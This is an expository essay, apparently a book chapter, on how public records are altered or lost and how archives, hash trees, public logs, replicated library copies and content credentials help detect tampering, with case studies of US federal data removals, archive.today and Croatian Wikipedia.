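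If readers relied on a page's owner to publish its earlier versions, they would depend on whoever made the changes to disclose them. EFF, an American digital rights group, points out that news articles are often edited or taken down, sometimes without notice, and that an archived page is often the only reliable record of the original story.

The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 had disappeared a decade later. According to the Internet Archive, its data scientist Sawood Alam estimates that the Wayback Machine holds about 15 percent of the vanished pages in Pew's study, so a missing snapshot is weak evidence that a page never existed.

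### Removed pages and datasets in the United States

On 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to office, the US government's personnel office told federal agencies to take down public material promoting "gender ideology" by the end of 31 January. The instruction carried out an executive order requiring the government to recognise only two sexes. In response, health officials removed pages about HIV and contraception, along with data from a national survey of teenagers' health. Separate orders against diversity programmes led to more removals.

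Officials gave different reasons for removing climate pages, and sometimes gave none. In 2025 the government's weather and ocean agency said it was moving the material on Climate.gov, its public education site, to its main website to comply with an order on scientific standards. After the site that held the national climate assessments went offline, NASA said it had no legal duty to host them. Yoder (2026), in *Energy Department removes more than 1,600 webpages from public website*, reports that the department removed consumer advice without explaining why.

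A new government can legitimately change the advice its agencies give, and every recent administration has rewritten federal websites. But doctors and researchers also use these sites as evidence, and Doctors for America sued over the removal of health pages. On 11 February 2025 Judge John Bates ordered health agencies to restore the 30 January versions of the pages the group had listed. In July he ruled that the removals had been unlawful, writing that the government was free to say what it wanted about gender but had to follow the procedures Congress had laid down. Farmers and environmental groups brought a separate case over the Agriculture Department's climate pages, and the department agreed to restore them before the court had ruled.

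Some of the health pages came back with a notice at the top saying that anything on them promoting gender ideology was "extremely inaccurate" and that the administration rejected it. The court had restored the text, but the agency that published it was now telling readers not to believe it.

Altered data can be harder to notice than a missing page. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (*The Lancet*, 2025), Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim compared federal health datasets with earlier versions. Of 232 datasets that agencies had modified in the first months of the new administration, 114 had substantial alterations, and few of these noted the change. In most cases someone had replaced the word "gender" with "sex", so people who had answered a question about their gender now appeared to have answered one about their sex. A researcher who downloaded only the new version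 would have had no reason to suspect this.

Since 2008, a group of libraries and universities has worked with the Internet Archive to copy federal websites at the end of each presidential term. This End of Term archive therefore had copies of many pages from before the removals began. Volunteers in the Data Rescue Project and other groups saved more, and the Harvard Library Innovation Lab copied over 300,000 datasets listed in the government's central catalogue. Crawlers often miss data that appears only when someone fills in a search form, so people had to download many of these databases separately.

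A rescued page may still be hard to find, because a reader generally needs its old address to look it up in the Wayback Machine. Republishing the material as an ordinary website solves this problem, because the site can appear in search results. By June 2026 a non-profit organisation had restored everything from Climate.gov, according to Techdirt's *NFP Restores All The Content From Climate.gov That Trump Attempted To Disappear* (2026). However, such a site lacks the government address that once let readers see who was responsible for the information.

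The removals have continued despite the court orders. In August 2026 The Guardian counted at least 28 deleted federal datasets and 338 modified ones, with health data the most affected, as quoted in *Trump 2.0 Has Deleted Or Altered Nearly 400 US Datasets* (lamplighter, 2026). It is not clear from these figures how many of the modifications changed what the data meant. In November the newspaper reported that thousands of government web pages were affected, as quoted in *Trump Quietly Scrubs Government Data* (Political Wire, 2026).

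Archives can do little about data that agencies stop collecting. *Trump escalates war on federal data* (Zapler, 2026) describes an administration that is reshaping or ending the collection of government data. If officials cancel a yearly survey in 2026, libraries may still hold the earlier results, but nobody can later recover the answers people would have given that year. That would leave less evidence to contradict a persuader's claims about 2026.

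### The altered snapshots at archive.today

The rescue of federal pages depended on archivists who did not want to change what they saved. In February 2026 Wikipedia editors found that the anonymous operator of another archive, archive.today, wanted to change pages it had saved. The site saves pages at users' request, and many people used it to read articles behind paywalls. It has no connection with the Internet Archive. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, records that archive.today was privately funded and refused donations until 2016, when it began asking for $800 a week.

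English Wikipedia had about 695,000 links to archive.today. Editors had added most of them as backups, so that readers could still check a citation if the original page disappeared. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, by Mitchsavl, describes how the site lost this role.

In January 2026, people noticed a suspicious script on archive.today's CAPTCHA page. It made each visitor's browser send requests to a small blog, in an attempt to overwhelm it with traffic. The blogger had earlier written about who might be running the archive. On 7 February, Wikipedia editors opened a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the site. Many were reluctant to stop, because some of their sources survived nowhere else.

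On 18 February editors produced evidence that the operator had changed some snapshots, replacing an alias of the operator's with the blogger's name. More than 200 editors took part in the discussion, which closed two days later with an agreement to remove the links and eventually block new ones.

Editors noticed the change without help from any technical safeguard. They were already examining the site because of the attack on the blog, and the substituted name was that of the person under attack. One editor posted archived copies of the altered pages, so others could check the evidence even if the operator later restored the original wording. As with the forgeries at Kew, a less conspicuous change might have gone unnoticed.

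One editor objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances and did not show that the operator tampered with snapshots in general. The known changes did concern a private quarrel, and nobody in the discussion showed that an article cited as a source had been altered. But editors could not easily find out whether any had been. They could compare a snapshot with the original page if it was still online, or with a copy in another archive. They had nothing to compare it with when neither existed, which was when they most needed the snapshot.

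Some editors suggested copying the snapshots to Wikipedia's own servers and stripping out any harmful code. This would have protected readers' browsers and stopped the operator from making further changes, but it would also have preserved any false text already in the snapshots.

The archive was vulnerable because of how it was run. One person could apparently change any snapshot, had a private reason to change some, and answered to no board, employer or outside auditor. The operator's anonymity made this worse, because the site lost standing but the operator's own reputation and career were not at risk.

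Wikipedia's editors had already blacklisted archive.today in 2013, after somebody used an unapproved bot to add links to it, but they reversed the decision in 2016. Over the next decade the site became so useful that it was hard to stop using it. French Wikipedia followed the English edition in 2026, but an administrator declined to block the site across all Wikimedia projects, because too many of them used it and one edition's decision was not enough.

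The Internet Archive is easier to hold to account. It has named directors, works with other libraries and has been sued by book publishers and record companies. But it too is a single organisation that keeps most of its snapshots itself, and ordinary readers have to trust that it hasn't altered them. They would depend less on that trust if archives and readers used methods for proving that a copy has not changed.

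An outsider may also be able to change what a reader sees without touching the stored copy. In *Rewriting History* (2017), the computer scientists Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed that they could make archived pages display false content. A web page usually consists of many files, some from other websites, and an archive may not have saved them all. When a browser loads the archived page, it may fetch a missing file from the live web. Whoever now controls that file's address, perhaps after buying a lapsed domain name, can supply a new file that changes what the reader sees. To rule this out, an investigator who relies on a snapshot in a dispute should check which parts of the page the archive saved, and when.

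### News publishers and the Internet Archive

Many newspaper publishers want AI companies to pay for using their articles, and fear that the companies could take them from the Wayback Machine for free.

In January 2026, Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez of Nieman Lab, a publication about the news business, found that 241 news sites had instructions barring at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. About 80 percent of these sites belonged to USA Today Co. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that by May the total was 382 sites in ten countries, including 342 local outlets. Five of the seven largest local news publishers in the United States owned many of the sites. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that the list also included European media.

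Part of the increase may come from a wider search. The January count used a database of 1,167 news sites, while the May count added sites the reporters had checked themselves and looked for more crawler names. The reporters examined robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages but that can't block them. Some publishers may have named the wrong crawler, because Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, said the Wayback Machine doesn't use one of those on the reporters' list. The figures therefore show how many publishers want to limit archiving, but give only a rough idea of how much journalism the Archive is missing.

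Pages saved before a block usually remain available. Fines Schlumberger explains that since 2017 the Archive has not applied robots.txt to its existing snapshots, and a publisher that wants them removed has to ask. The Archive mainly loses articles published after a block begins.

#### The publishers' case

Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at The Guardian, told Nieman Lab that AI businesses look for "readily available, structured databases of content", according to Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. He was particularly worried about the Internet Archive's programming interfaces, which let software request material in bulk. The Guardian limited the Archive's access but did not fully block it, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine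 "an amazing resource" but said material placed there would reach the big AI companies and "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI".

These fears make commercial sense even if nobody has yet taken an article this way. A publisher that is negotiating a licence, or suing over past copying as The New York Times is, has less to sell if a free copy is available elsewhere. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, wrote of the blocks, "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational." According to Nieman Lab, he added that AI scraping, the automatic copying of web pages, had broken the loose social contract that made the Internet Archive possible.

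#### The Archive's reply

Graham calls the publishers' concerns understandable but unfounded. He says the Wayback Machine is built for human readers, and that his team limits how fast anyone can download material and watches for new patterns of scraping. The terms of use allow only scholarship and research, but the technical limits matter more, because a company willing to ignore a publisher's wishes might ignore those terms too.

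The Archive also argues that publishers need it. More than 100 news articles a month cite or rely on material in the Wayback Machine. Graham recalls a senior researcher at The New York Times thanking him because the paper's staff had found material there that their own archives lacked. The Times had blocked one of the Archive's crawlers as early as 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so fear of today's AI companies cannot fully explain its policy.

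#### Whether AI companies have taken news this way

No publisher has given Nieman Lab evidence that an AI company scraped its articles from the Wayback Machine. Deck told an interviewer that many publishers had acted out of fear that it could happen. Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) calls the publishers' reason purely theoretical.

That goes a little too far, because AI developers have used some of the Internet Archive's material. The Next Web cites a 2023 finding that the Archive's data appeared in datasets used to train AI models. This does not establish that developers took news articles against the owners' wishes, and the Archive's present limits may work better than whatever was in place when those datasets were compiled.

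Common Crawl, a separate non-profit that copies much of the web and offers the copies as a free download, gives a stronger reason for suspicion. PPC Land reports that the journalist Alex Reisner found it had supplied AI companies with paywalled articles despite publishers' objections. Its public search tool also returned misleading results. The tool showed no captures of The New York Times for any crawl between 2013 and 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. Reisner found the same fault for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher concluded from the tool that its articles were gone.

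Common Crawl denies that it does "the AI industry's dirty work" and says that it documents every dataset and logs every update. It fairly points out that researchers in many fields use its data. But publishers who heard Common Crawl's assurances and then read Reisner's findings may not accept similar assurances from the Internet Archive, even though its Wayback Machine restricts the bulk downloads that Common Crawl exists to provide.

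#### No settlement yet

The two sides were still talking in May, according to Graham. In June more than 20,000 people signed a letter asking news organisations to let the Archive crawl their sites again, and over 200 journalists had already signed a statement supporting it. That month the Archive, the Poynter Institute, and Investigative Reporters and Editors held a meeting on preserving local news (beSpacific, *National Summit on Local News Preservation Report*, 2026). The three organisations also run a training programme that gives participating newsrooms free use of preservation services the Archive normally charges for. The programme takes three groups a year (Poynter, 2025), so it will not quickly replace the archiving that crawlers did automatically for hundreds of newspapers.

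The large publishers have put more effort into bargaining with AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that in October The New York Times, the news agency AFP and The Economist were among more than 40 new members of SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news. If those talks led to reliable payment, publishers would have less reason to fear an archive. But in late November Fines Schlumberger still listed the blocks among the Archive's unresolved conflicts and mentioned no agreement.

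British law offers a possible compromise. Since 2013 it has let the British Library and five other libraries copy UK websites without asking each owner, but readers must visit a library to see most of the copies. This protects the record well and makes it hard for AI companies to scrape, but it also makes the record much harder for people to reach, especially if they want to check a disputed article from home. An archive could also save articles now and open them to the public after some years, which would leave publishers free to license recent news. Neither approach would help a reader catch a newspaper quietly changing a story the next day.

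If outside archives can't save a news site, only the publisher has a record of its web pages. Library databases hold the text of many newspapers, but they don't necessarily record each change to an online article. Fortune (2026) observes that a copy held by a third party is harder to corrupt and can be used to hold an outlet to account when it revises a story after publication. Outside archives can also preserve articles after a publisher closes. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local news, says he relies on the Wayback Machine for articles from defunct outlets.

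Salon, one of the first magazines founded on the web, announced in November 2026 that it would stop publishing after 31 years. Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism* says the Wayback Machine has more than 250,000 Salon articles, because the Archive had been saving the site for nearly three decades. If one of the 342 local outlets closes after several years of blocking crawlers, its readers may find no snapshots from after the block began.

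## Timestamps, hash trees and many copies

Readers of the Wayback Machine mostly have to trust its keeper. Since the early 1990s, cryptographers and librarians have looked for ways to check a record without that trust. Most of their methods let outsiders detect a change if they check for one, but don't stop the keeper from making it.

### Linked timestamps

An inventor can prove the date of an idea with a bound notebook, because an inserted page would show. Editing a computer file leaves no such trace. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked how anyone could prove a file's date. One way is to deposit a copy with a company that records the day it arrived, but the company might lose the copy, read it, or agree to record a false date.

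A hash solves the problems of loss and privacy. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The client sends only the hash, so the company never sees the document. The company adds the date, signs the result with a secret key and returns it as a receipt, so it has nothing to store.

To stop the company from lying about dates, Haber and Stornetta linked the receipts. Suppose the company issues a receipt to Ana on Monday and the next one to Ben a minute later. Ben's receipt contains Ana's hash, and the company tells Ana that Ben came next. To slip a new document into Monday's sequence on Friday, the company would have to add that document's hash to receipts that Ben and later clients already hold. It can't issue a receipt for next Monday either, because that receipt must contain hashes that clients haven't sent yet.

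Someone who doubts Ana's date can ask Ben for his receipt, then ask the next client, and so on for as long as they like. Haber and Stornetta saw one way to cheat, which was to fabricate a chain of receipts longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

They also proposed a scheme that doesn't rely on a company. The document's hash selects other users, in effect at random, who must each sign and date it. If half of all users were willing to cheat and the scheme required 40 signatures, a forger would have to try about a trillion versions of a document to find one whose hash selected only willing cheaters.

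Publishing a hash where nobody can withdraw it makes a fabricated chain much harder to pass off as genuine. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested publishing the hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places keep on microfilm. The company Surety has used this scheme since 1995. *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the then-current hash in The New York Times.

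A timestamp proves only that a document existed by a certain date. If the stamp is from Monday, the author may still have written the document years before. To prove that it is no older than Monday, the author has to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as Monday's closing share prices.

### A hash tree over four records

A newspaper can't print a hash for every document, so Bayer and colleagues used a tree to combine many hashes into one. A toy hash can show how this works. It adds up the letters in an entry, counting from a = 1 to z = 26, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the town in the earlier example, where a county laboratory found lead in the wells in 1987, has a ledger with four entries. The entry "North well lead" adds up to 149, so its hash is 49.

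Combining two hashes means adding 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and again keeping the last two digits. The first two entries have hashes of 49 and 57, so their combined hash is 46, the last two digits of 3 × 49 + 7 × 57 = 546. Combining the two pairs' hashes in the same way produces a single hash for the whole ledger, which cryptographers call the root.

Years later, someone working for the company that wants the land changes "lead" to "clean" in the third entry.

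| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| "north well lead" | 49 | 49 |
| "south well lead" | 57 | 57 |
| "east well lead" (later "east well clean") | 19 | 32 |
| "west well clean" | 54 | 54 |
| North and south combined | 46 | 46 |
| East and west combined | 35 | 74 |
| Root | 83 | 56 |

If the laboratory had printed the number 83 in the local newspaper in 1987, anyone who recomputed the root from the altered ledger would get 56 and know that something had changed.

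The toy hash is too weak for real use. "Deal" has the same total as "lead", and there are only 100 possible values, so a forger could soon find a wording that matched the original's value. SHA-256, a standard modern hash, has a 78-digit number of possible values, and nobody knows how to find two files that share one.

A resident who has only the east well's entry can prove it was in the ledger. She needs two other numbers, the west well's hash (54) and the combined hash for north and south (46). Her entry's hash is 19. Combining 19 with 54 gives 35, and combining 46 with 35 gives 83, the number in the newspaper.

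In a hash tree, a proof that one record belongs to a collection of four needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the collection adds one more. Doubling a single record 20 times gives 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Someone following a simple chain of receipts might have to check a million of them.

A root also covers the list of documents as a whole. If an archive computes a root over all the documents in a digital file when the file arrives, adding a document later, as the forger did at Kew, changes the root just as altering one would.

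### Public logs

The best-known working system of this kind protects web browsing. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company, called a certificate authority, confirms that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which authorities list the certificates they issue. Major browsers, including Chrome and Safari, now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from the logs' operators to include it.

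Each log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot remove or change old ones undetected. The operator regularly publishes a signed root of the whole log. Suppose a log begins with the four entries above, whose root is 83, and then gains four more with a combined hash of 20. The new root must be the last two digits of 3 × 83 + 7 × 20 = 389, which are 89. Anyone who kept the old root can do this sum. If the operator had altered the east well's entry, the old half would have a root of 56, and the new root would be 08.

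The logs accept both legitimate and false certificates, but they let Google, or any other site owner, check for certificates it never requested. A log's operator could still show different roots to different people, so anyone monitoring a log also has to compare the roots they receive with those others receive.

A web archive could publish a root every day in the same way. If archive.today had done this, its operator could not have changed a name in old snapshots without creating a mismatch with the earlier roots. But an editor would still have had to compare the snapshots with those roots, and few people would think to check a page they had no reason to suspect.

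### Libraries that vote

A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but restoring the original requires a copy. When academic journals moved online, libraries began renting access to the publisher's copy, with no guarantee that it would last. LOCKSS, short for "lots of copies keep stuff safe", is a Stanford University project that lets libraries hold their own copies again. About 50 libraries had been testing it since 1999. In 2003, *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues) presented a new design meant to withstand attack.

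Each library runs a cheap computer that collects the journals it subscribes to. Every three months or so, the computer picks a random sample of other libraries with the same volume and requests a hash of each library's copy. As *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* explains, the request includes a number that each library must hash together with its copy, so a library that has lost the volume can't reuse an old answer.

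If nearly all the hashes match the library's own, its computer does nothing until the next poll. If nearly all of them differ, the computer treats its copy as damaged and fetches a replacement from one of the libraries whose hashes differed. If the vote is split, the computer raises an alarm and a person has to investigate.

The alarm works because accidents and attacks affect the votes differently. Failing disks damage copies at different times and in different ways, so a damaged copy usually disagrees with all the others. An attacker who wants readers to see a particular false text has to plant it in many libraries, and some votes are likely to be close before it has reached most of them.

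Maniatis and colleagues simulated attacks on 1,000 libraries by an opponent who had unlimited computing power and secretly controlled some of the libraries from the start. For up to 20 simulated years, those libraries behaved honestly and got onto other libraries' contact lists. Then they began voting for the false text, but only in polls they were sure to win without raising an alarm.

The designers called the damage irrecoverable once more than half of all copies were false. With the best settings tested, an attacker who began with 34 percent of the libraries never caused irrecoverable damage. A reader's chance of finding a false copy rose by only 2.7 percentage points beyond what the initial takeover had caused. An attacker who began with between 35 percent and 40 percent, the highest share tested, succeeded in at most 12 percent of runs.

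Much of this resistance came from how libraries updated their contact lists. After every poll, each library added some institutions that its staff knew personally, which made it harder for the attacker to fill the list with accomplices. When libraries added fewer familiar institutions, an attacker needed a smaller share to do permanent damage.

The design was weaker against an attacker who only wanted to waste the libraries' time. About 60 machines constantly calling polls could stop all 1,000 libraries from completing their own, although this would set off an alarm after about nine months. These results came from simulations of software that no library had yet installed, and the designers said they had not shown that their simulated attacker used the best possible strategy.

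LOCKSS also protected stored copies better than it protected what people read. A library's computer gave readers the publisher's version when it was available, and the library's own copy only when it wasn't. If a publisher quietly rewrote an article, a reader could have seen the new text while 50 libraries still held the original.

### Why independence matters more than the number of copies

Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 chance of planting a false text in any one of seven copies, and that success with one copy doesn't affect the chance with another. To win a majority he needs at least four. There are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven, so the chance of getting exactly four is

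35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0026

The chances of getting five, six or seven add less than 0.0002, so the attacker's total chance of controlling the majority is about 0.003.

If one administrator runs all seven copies, the attacker only has to bribe or deceive that person. The attacker's chance of success is then 0.1, about 37 times higher, and the other six copies add no protection against this attack.

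Most real arrangements fall between these cases. Suppose seven libraries have separate staff but use the same software, and the attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw that lets him into all of them. His chance of controlling a majority rises from under 0.3 percent to nearly 1.3 percent, so the shared software is a bigger danger than all the separate attacks combined. For this reason, Maniatis and colleagues assumed that libraries would use several independently written versions of the LOCKSS software.

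### ARCHANGEL

The UK National Archives tried sharing hashes, instead of copies, among several countries. From July 2017 to July 2019 it worked with the University of Surrey and the Open Data Institute on ARCHANGEL, a project to build a blockchain for archives. A blockchain is a list of linked hashes like Haber and Stornetta's, except that every participant keeps the whole list and a majority must agree to each addition.

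*ARCHANGEL* (Collomosse, Bui and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of evidence to a public inquiry, which an archive may keep closed for most of a century. The archive records a hash when the papers arrive, and archives abroad can guard that hash without seeing the papers. When the archive opens the papers, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they have not changed.

Digital archives complicated the plan because they change their files on purpose. Few modern computers can open a document from WordStar, a popular word processor of the 1980s, so an archive may convert it to a newer format. The text looks the same, but the hash is completely different. In *Underscoring archival authenticity with blockchain technology*, Bell, Collomosse and colleagues (2019) suggest publishing hashes of the original, the converted version and the conversion program, so that outsiders can repeat the conversion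 and compare the results.

For video, Bui, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *ARCHANGEL*, trained neural networks to compute a fingerprint that still matches after a change of format but not after a change of content. They tested it by cutting one to ten seconds from recordings or replacing that stretch with noise. The system detected 92.5 percent of the altered recordings of court hearings and 75.6 percent of the altered recordings of the 1992 Olympics. About 8 percent of its alarms about court hearings were false.

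The new method reliably detected changes of around three seconds or more but performed poorly on changes shorter than two. This is a serious gap for court records, because a half-second cut can remove the word "not" from a witness's answer. An ordinary hash would detect the cut, but only if the file had never been converted, so an archive using the new method should also keep the original file.

Bell and colleagues thought the network needed at least seven participants, including some from outside the archive sector, such as news organisations. The trial that Bui and colleagues describe had seven computers that could approve additions, but only three belonged to the archives of the United Kingdom, Norway and Estonia. The other four were for testing and control. If the project team ran them, as seems likely, it could have outvoted the archives. That is harmless in a trial, but a permanent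 network set up this way would have the same weakness as seven copies under one administrator.

The University of Surrey's *ARCHANGEL* lists the national archives of Australia and the United States as further trial sites. The newest item on the ARCHANGEL website dates from June 2019, which suggests the pilot did not become a permanent service under that name.

### Content credentials

An archive can record a file's hash only once it has the file, which may be years after someone made it. Content credentials start earlier, in the camera or the program that creates a picture. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

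A camera that follows the standard attaches a signed record to each photograph, including a hash of the image. The manufacturer vouches for the camera's key, much as a certificate authority vouches for a website. Goedecke explains that Photoshop adds its own signed entry when someone edits the picture and leaves the camera's in place, and that ChatGPT signs the images it generates. Software can check whether anyone has tampered with the record, whether it belongs to the picture and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA (2025) says these credentials are "not a cure-all for misinformation" and should work alongside fact-checking and methods for detecting fakes.

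In 2026 such signatures are spreading faster among cameras than among archives. Gregory (2026) says in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Google has built credentials into its Pixel phones and that OpenAI and TikTok also use the standard. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* signs still images but not video, and Sony opened it to individual photographers in December (Stout, *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*).

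Newsrooms are more hesitant. In July 2026 the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC (2026), described media organisations as still "exploring" the technology. Museums and archives have begun to get the tools. Fotoware, a Norwegian company that makes software for managing image collections, added support for credentials in September, according to blooloop's *Fotoware launches Content Authenticity for complete C2PA support in the DAM* (2026). Museums that use the software can now preserve credentials, but this does not show how many do.

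Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September. Apple (2026) says the sensor in the main camera can "sign every pixel it sees". According to Gregory, who has spent more than a decade developing such tools at the human rights group WITNESS, the photographer switches to a special mode, in which the sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter it. The phone also records the earliest and latest times the photographer could have taken the picture.

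If the photographer later wants proof, Apple's servers check the sensor's signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the picture. Apple uses the same signature for every such picture, so the signature doesn't reveal whose phone took it. The photographer can still edit the ordinary version, but the signed one will show whatever the editing removed.

All these systems depend on keeping the device's key secret. Young and Vaughan (2026), in a study for Microsoft, examine technical and psychological attacks on these systems and recommend better protection for the hardware that holds the keys. Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot of a signed photograph doesn't carry the original signature, so a missing credential isn't evidence that a picture is fake.

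### Authentic records of false claims

A valid signature or hash shows that a file has not changed since a certain date, but not that its contents were true. The Burdenko Commission signed its false report on Katyn in January 1944. If someone had hashed the report then and printed the hash in *Pravda*, every exact copy would still pass the check today.

Cameras have the same limitation. Apple Security Research promises that a reference image is "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor", which would also be true of a staged scene or a photograph of a fake on a screen. Gregory notes that the company's technical paper does not specify whether Apple's fraud checks look for pictures of screens. Sony's cameras can check that the subject was three-dimensional, but no camera can detect whether the people in front of it are actors.

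### Old recordings without credentials

Holocaust survivors recorded their testimony decades before content credentials existed. The Global Authentic Memory Initiative, a Munich non-profit that works with memorials and the German Federal Archives, argues that this will make people trust the recordings less. As certified pictures become normal, people may dismiss anything without a certificate, and one comment that a recording "could be AI-generated" may be enough to cast doubt on it.

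The initiative wants archives to hash and timestamp their holdings now, and to sign the hashes so that anyone can see which institution vouched for them. It argues that a timestamp from 2026 will be stronger evidence than one from 2030, because most people can't yet fabricate records convincingly.

That argument is weaker for photographs and short clips, which anyone can already fake well enough to fool many viewers. A 2026 timestamp on a photograph from 1944 can't rule out changes made in the 82 years between. The argument is more persuasive for a filmed interview of several hours, which is harder to invent without contradictions. Bell and colleagues also warn that if an archive waits to hash its files until people doubt them, it will be too late, since a hash made then can't show what a file was like before.

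The initiative may also overstate how much an old recording depends on a certificate. An interview from the 1980s may survive on its original tape, with a dated catalogue entry, a printed transcript and copies in other libraries. A forger would have to fake all of these so that they matched. But people who see only a clip on their phones won't see these records and may not look for them.

No one has tested whether certificates on new pictures make people doubt old ones. The experiments on the liar's dividend involved politicians who denied recent scandals, and participants saw no certificates.

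### Signatures age

A digital signature is secure only as long as nobody can work out the signer's secret key. With RSA, a widely used method, that means factoring a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. The company behind RSA once published a series of these numbers as a challenge. In 2020 a team factored one of 829 bits, then a record, and in September 2026 others used AI to help factor larger ones.

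Cryptographers have long warned that an organisation with enough computing power could break 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were common until the early 2010s. Anyone who recovers one can write a document now, date it 2005 and sign it in the original owner's name. Newer RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits and are far harder to break, so this weakness doesn't threaten a photograph signed today.

Bayer and colleagues described the remedy in 1992. Before the old method fails, the archive timestamps the document and its signature together with a newer method. The new timestamp proves that the signature existed when only the real signer could have made it. The archive has to include the document, which Haber and Stornetta had missed a year earlier. If it renews only the old certificate and someone later learns to make two files with the same hash under the old method, a forger could attach that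 certificate to a different document.

This worry was reasonable. Both papers mentioned a hash function by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest that seemed reasonably secure, but by the mid-1990s a researcher had found pairs of files for which it produced the same hash.

Bell and colleagues estimate that cryptographic systems last about 20 years. Evidence that an archive keeps closed for 80 years would therefore need about three renewals, and staff could not make up for a missed one later. LOCKSS avoids the problem of stolen keys because its libraries keep no long-term secrets. A hash in an old newspaper is also safe from factoring because there is no key to recover, and it relies instead on the printed copies and the strength of the hash.

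### Who trusts the certifier

Collomosse and colleagues hoped that ARCHANGEL would lead people to trust an archive because of its technology rather than its reputation. Wihbey (2025), in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever*, doubts that this can work. He argues that a certificate is meaningless to citizens who distrust the certifier or misunderstand the technology, and that many people online no longer care whether what they see is authentic.

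He is right about most readers, who will never recompute a root and must take somebody's word that it matches. In the formula for settled belief, a hash protects the institution's position, a, but raises its weight, u, only among people who accept the check. Still, a shared log lets readers rely on someone other than the institution. Someone who distrusts the British government may believe a newspaper or an Estonian archive that has held the same hash for twenty years. An archive could therefore choose partners that its likely critics already trust, which is a good reason to include the news organisations and transparency groups that Bell and colleagues had in mind.

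Nobody has yet shown that this persuades the public. Collomosse and colleagues demonstrated their first version to 13 records professionals, who thought it would help archives defend their records. They warned that the public would need a clear explanation of why it should trust a blockchain.

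## Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia: why one was captured

Wikipedia already has much of what the designers of public logs wanted. It keeps every version of every article, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Anyone can read these histories or copy the whole encyclopedia. Still, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from about 2011 to 2020 and used it to play down the crimes of a fascist regime. They could do this without falsifying the logs because they could decide which version readers saw.

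Volunteers write Wikipedia in more than 300 language editions. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit, runs the servers but rarely intervenes in what the articles say. Each edition makes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors.

### The Jasenovac article

The Ustasha, a Croatian fascist movement, governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and killed hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. Jasenovac was its largest camp, and the memorial there has identified more than 83,000 victims by name. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) notes that the English, German, French and Spanish editions accurately called Jasenovac a "concentration and extermination camp". Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp".

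The article also placed historians' estimates of the dead beside the much lower figures of known deniers, as if both deserved equal weight. Readers may find this harder to spot than a false statement, because the accurate estimates were still on the page.

One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, and cited a rule against hate speech. Another editor told Kharazian and colleagues that administrators watched the list of recent changes and repeatedly deleted contributions on gay and transgender subjects, supposedly because of faults in language or style. The group agreed its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them to other editors as settled.

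The group also controlled the checks on its conduct. On Wikipedia, "bureaucrats" appoint administrators, and "checkusers" can see technical data that reveals whether one person is running several accounts. The group gave these roles to friends and used false accounts to rig elections. In a small community, a few false accounts can be enough. If 20 people vote 12 to 8 against a candidate, five false supporters turn the result into a 13 to 12 win. The checkusers who should have caught this belonged to the group, and one of them eventually fabricated data to try to clear himself.

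Editors complained for years on the site where volunteers from all editions discuss shared problems. Croatia's education minister warned students against using the Croatian edition in 2013, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight published an investigation into the Jasenovac article. By 2020 volunteers had removed many of the administrators and banned the worst offenders from Wikipedia altogether. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the Wikimedia Foundation with a ban, but Kharazian and colleagues attribute the clean-up largely to volunteers.

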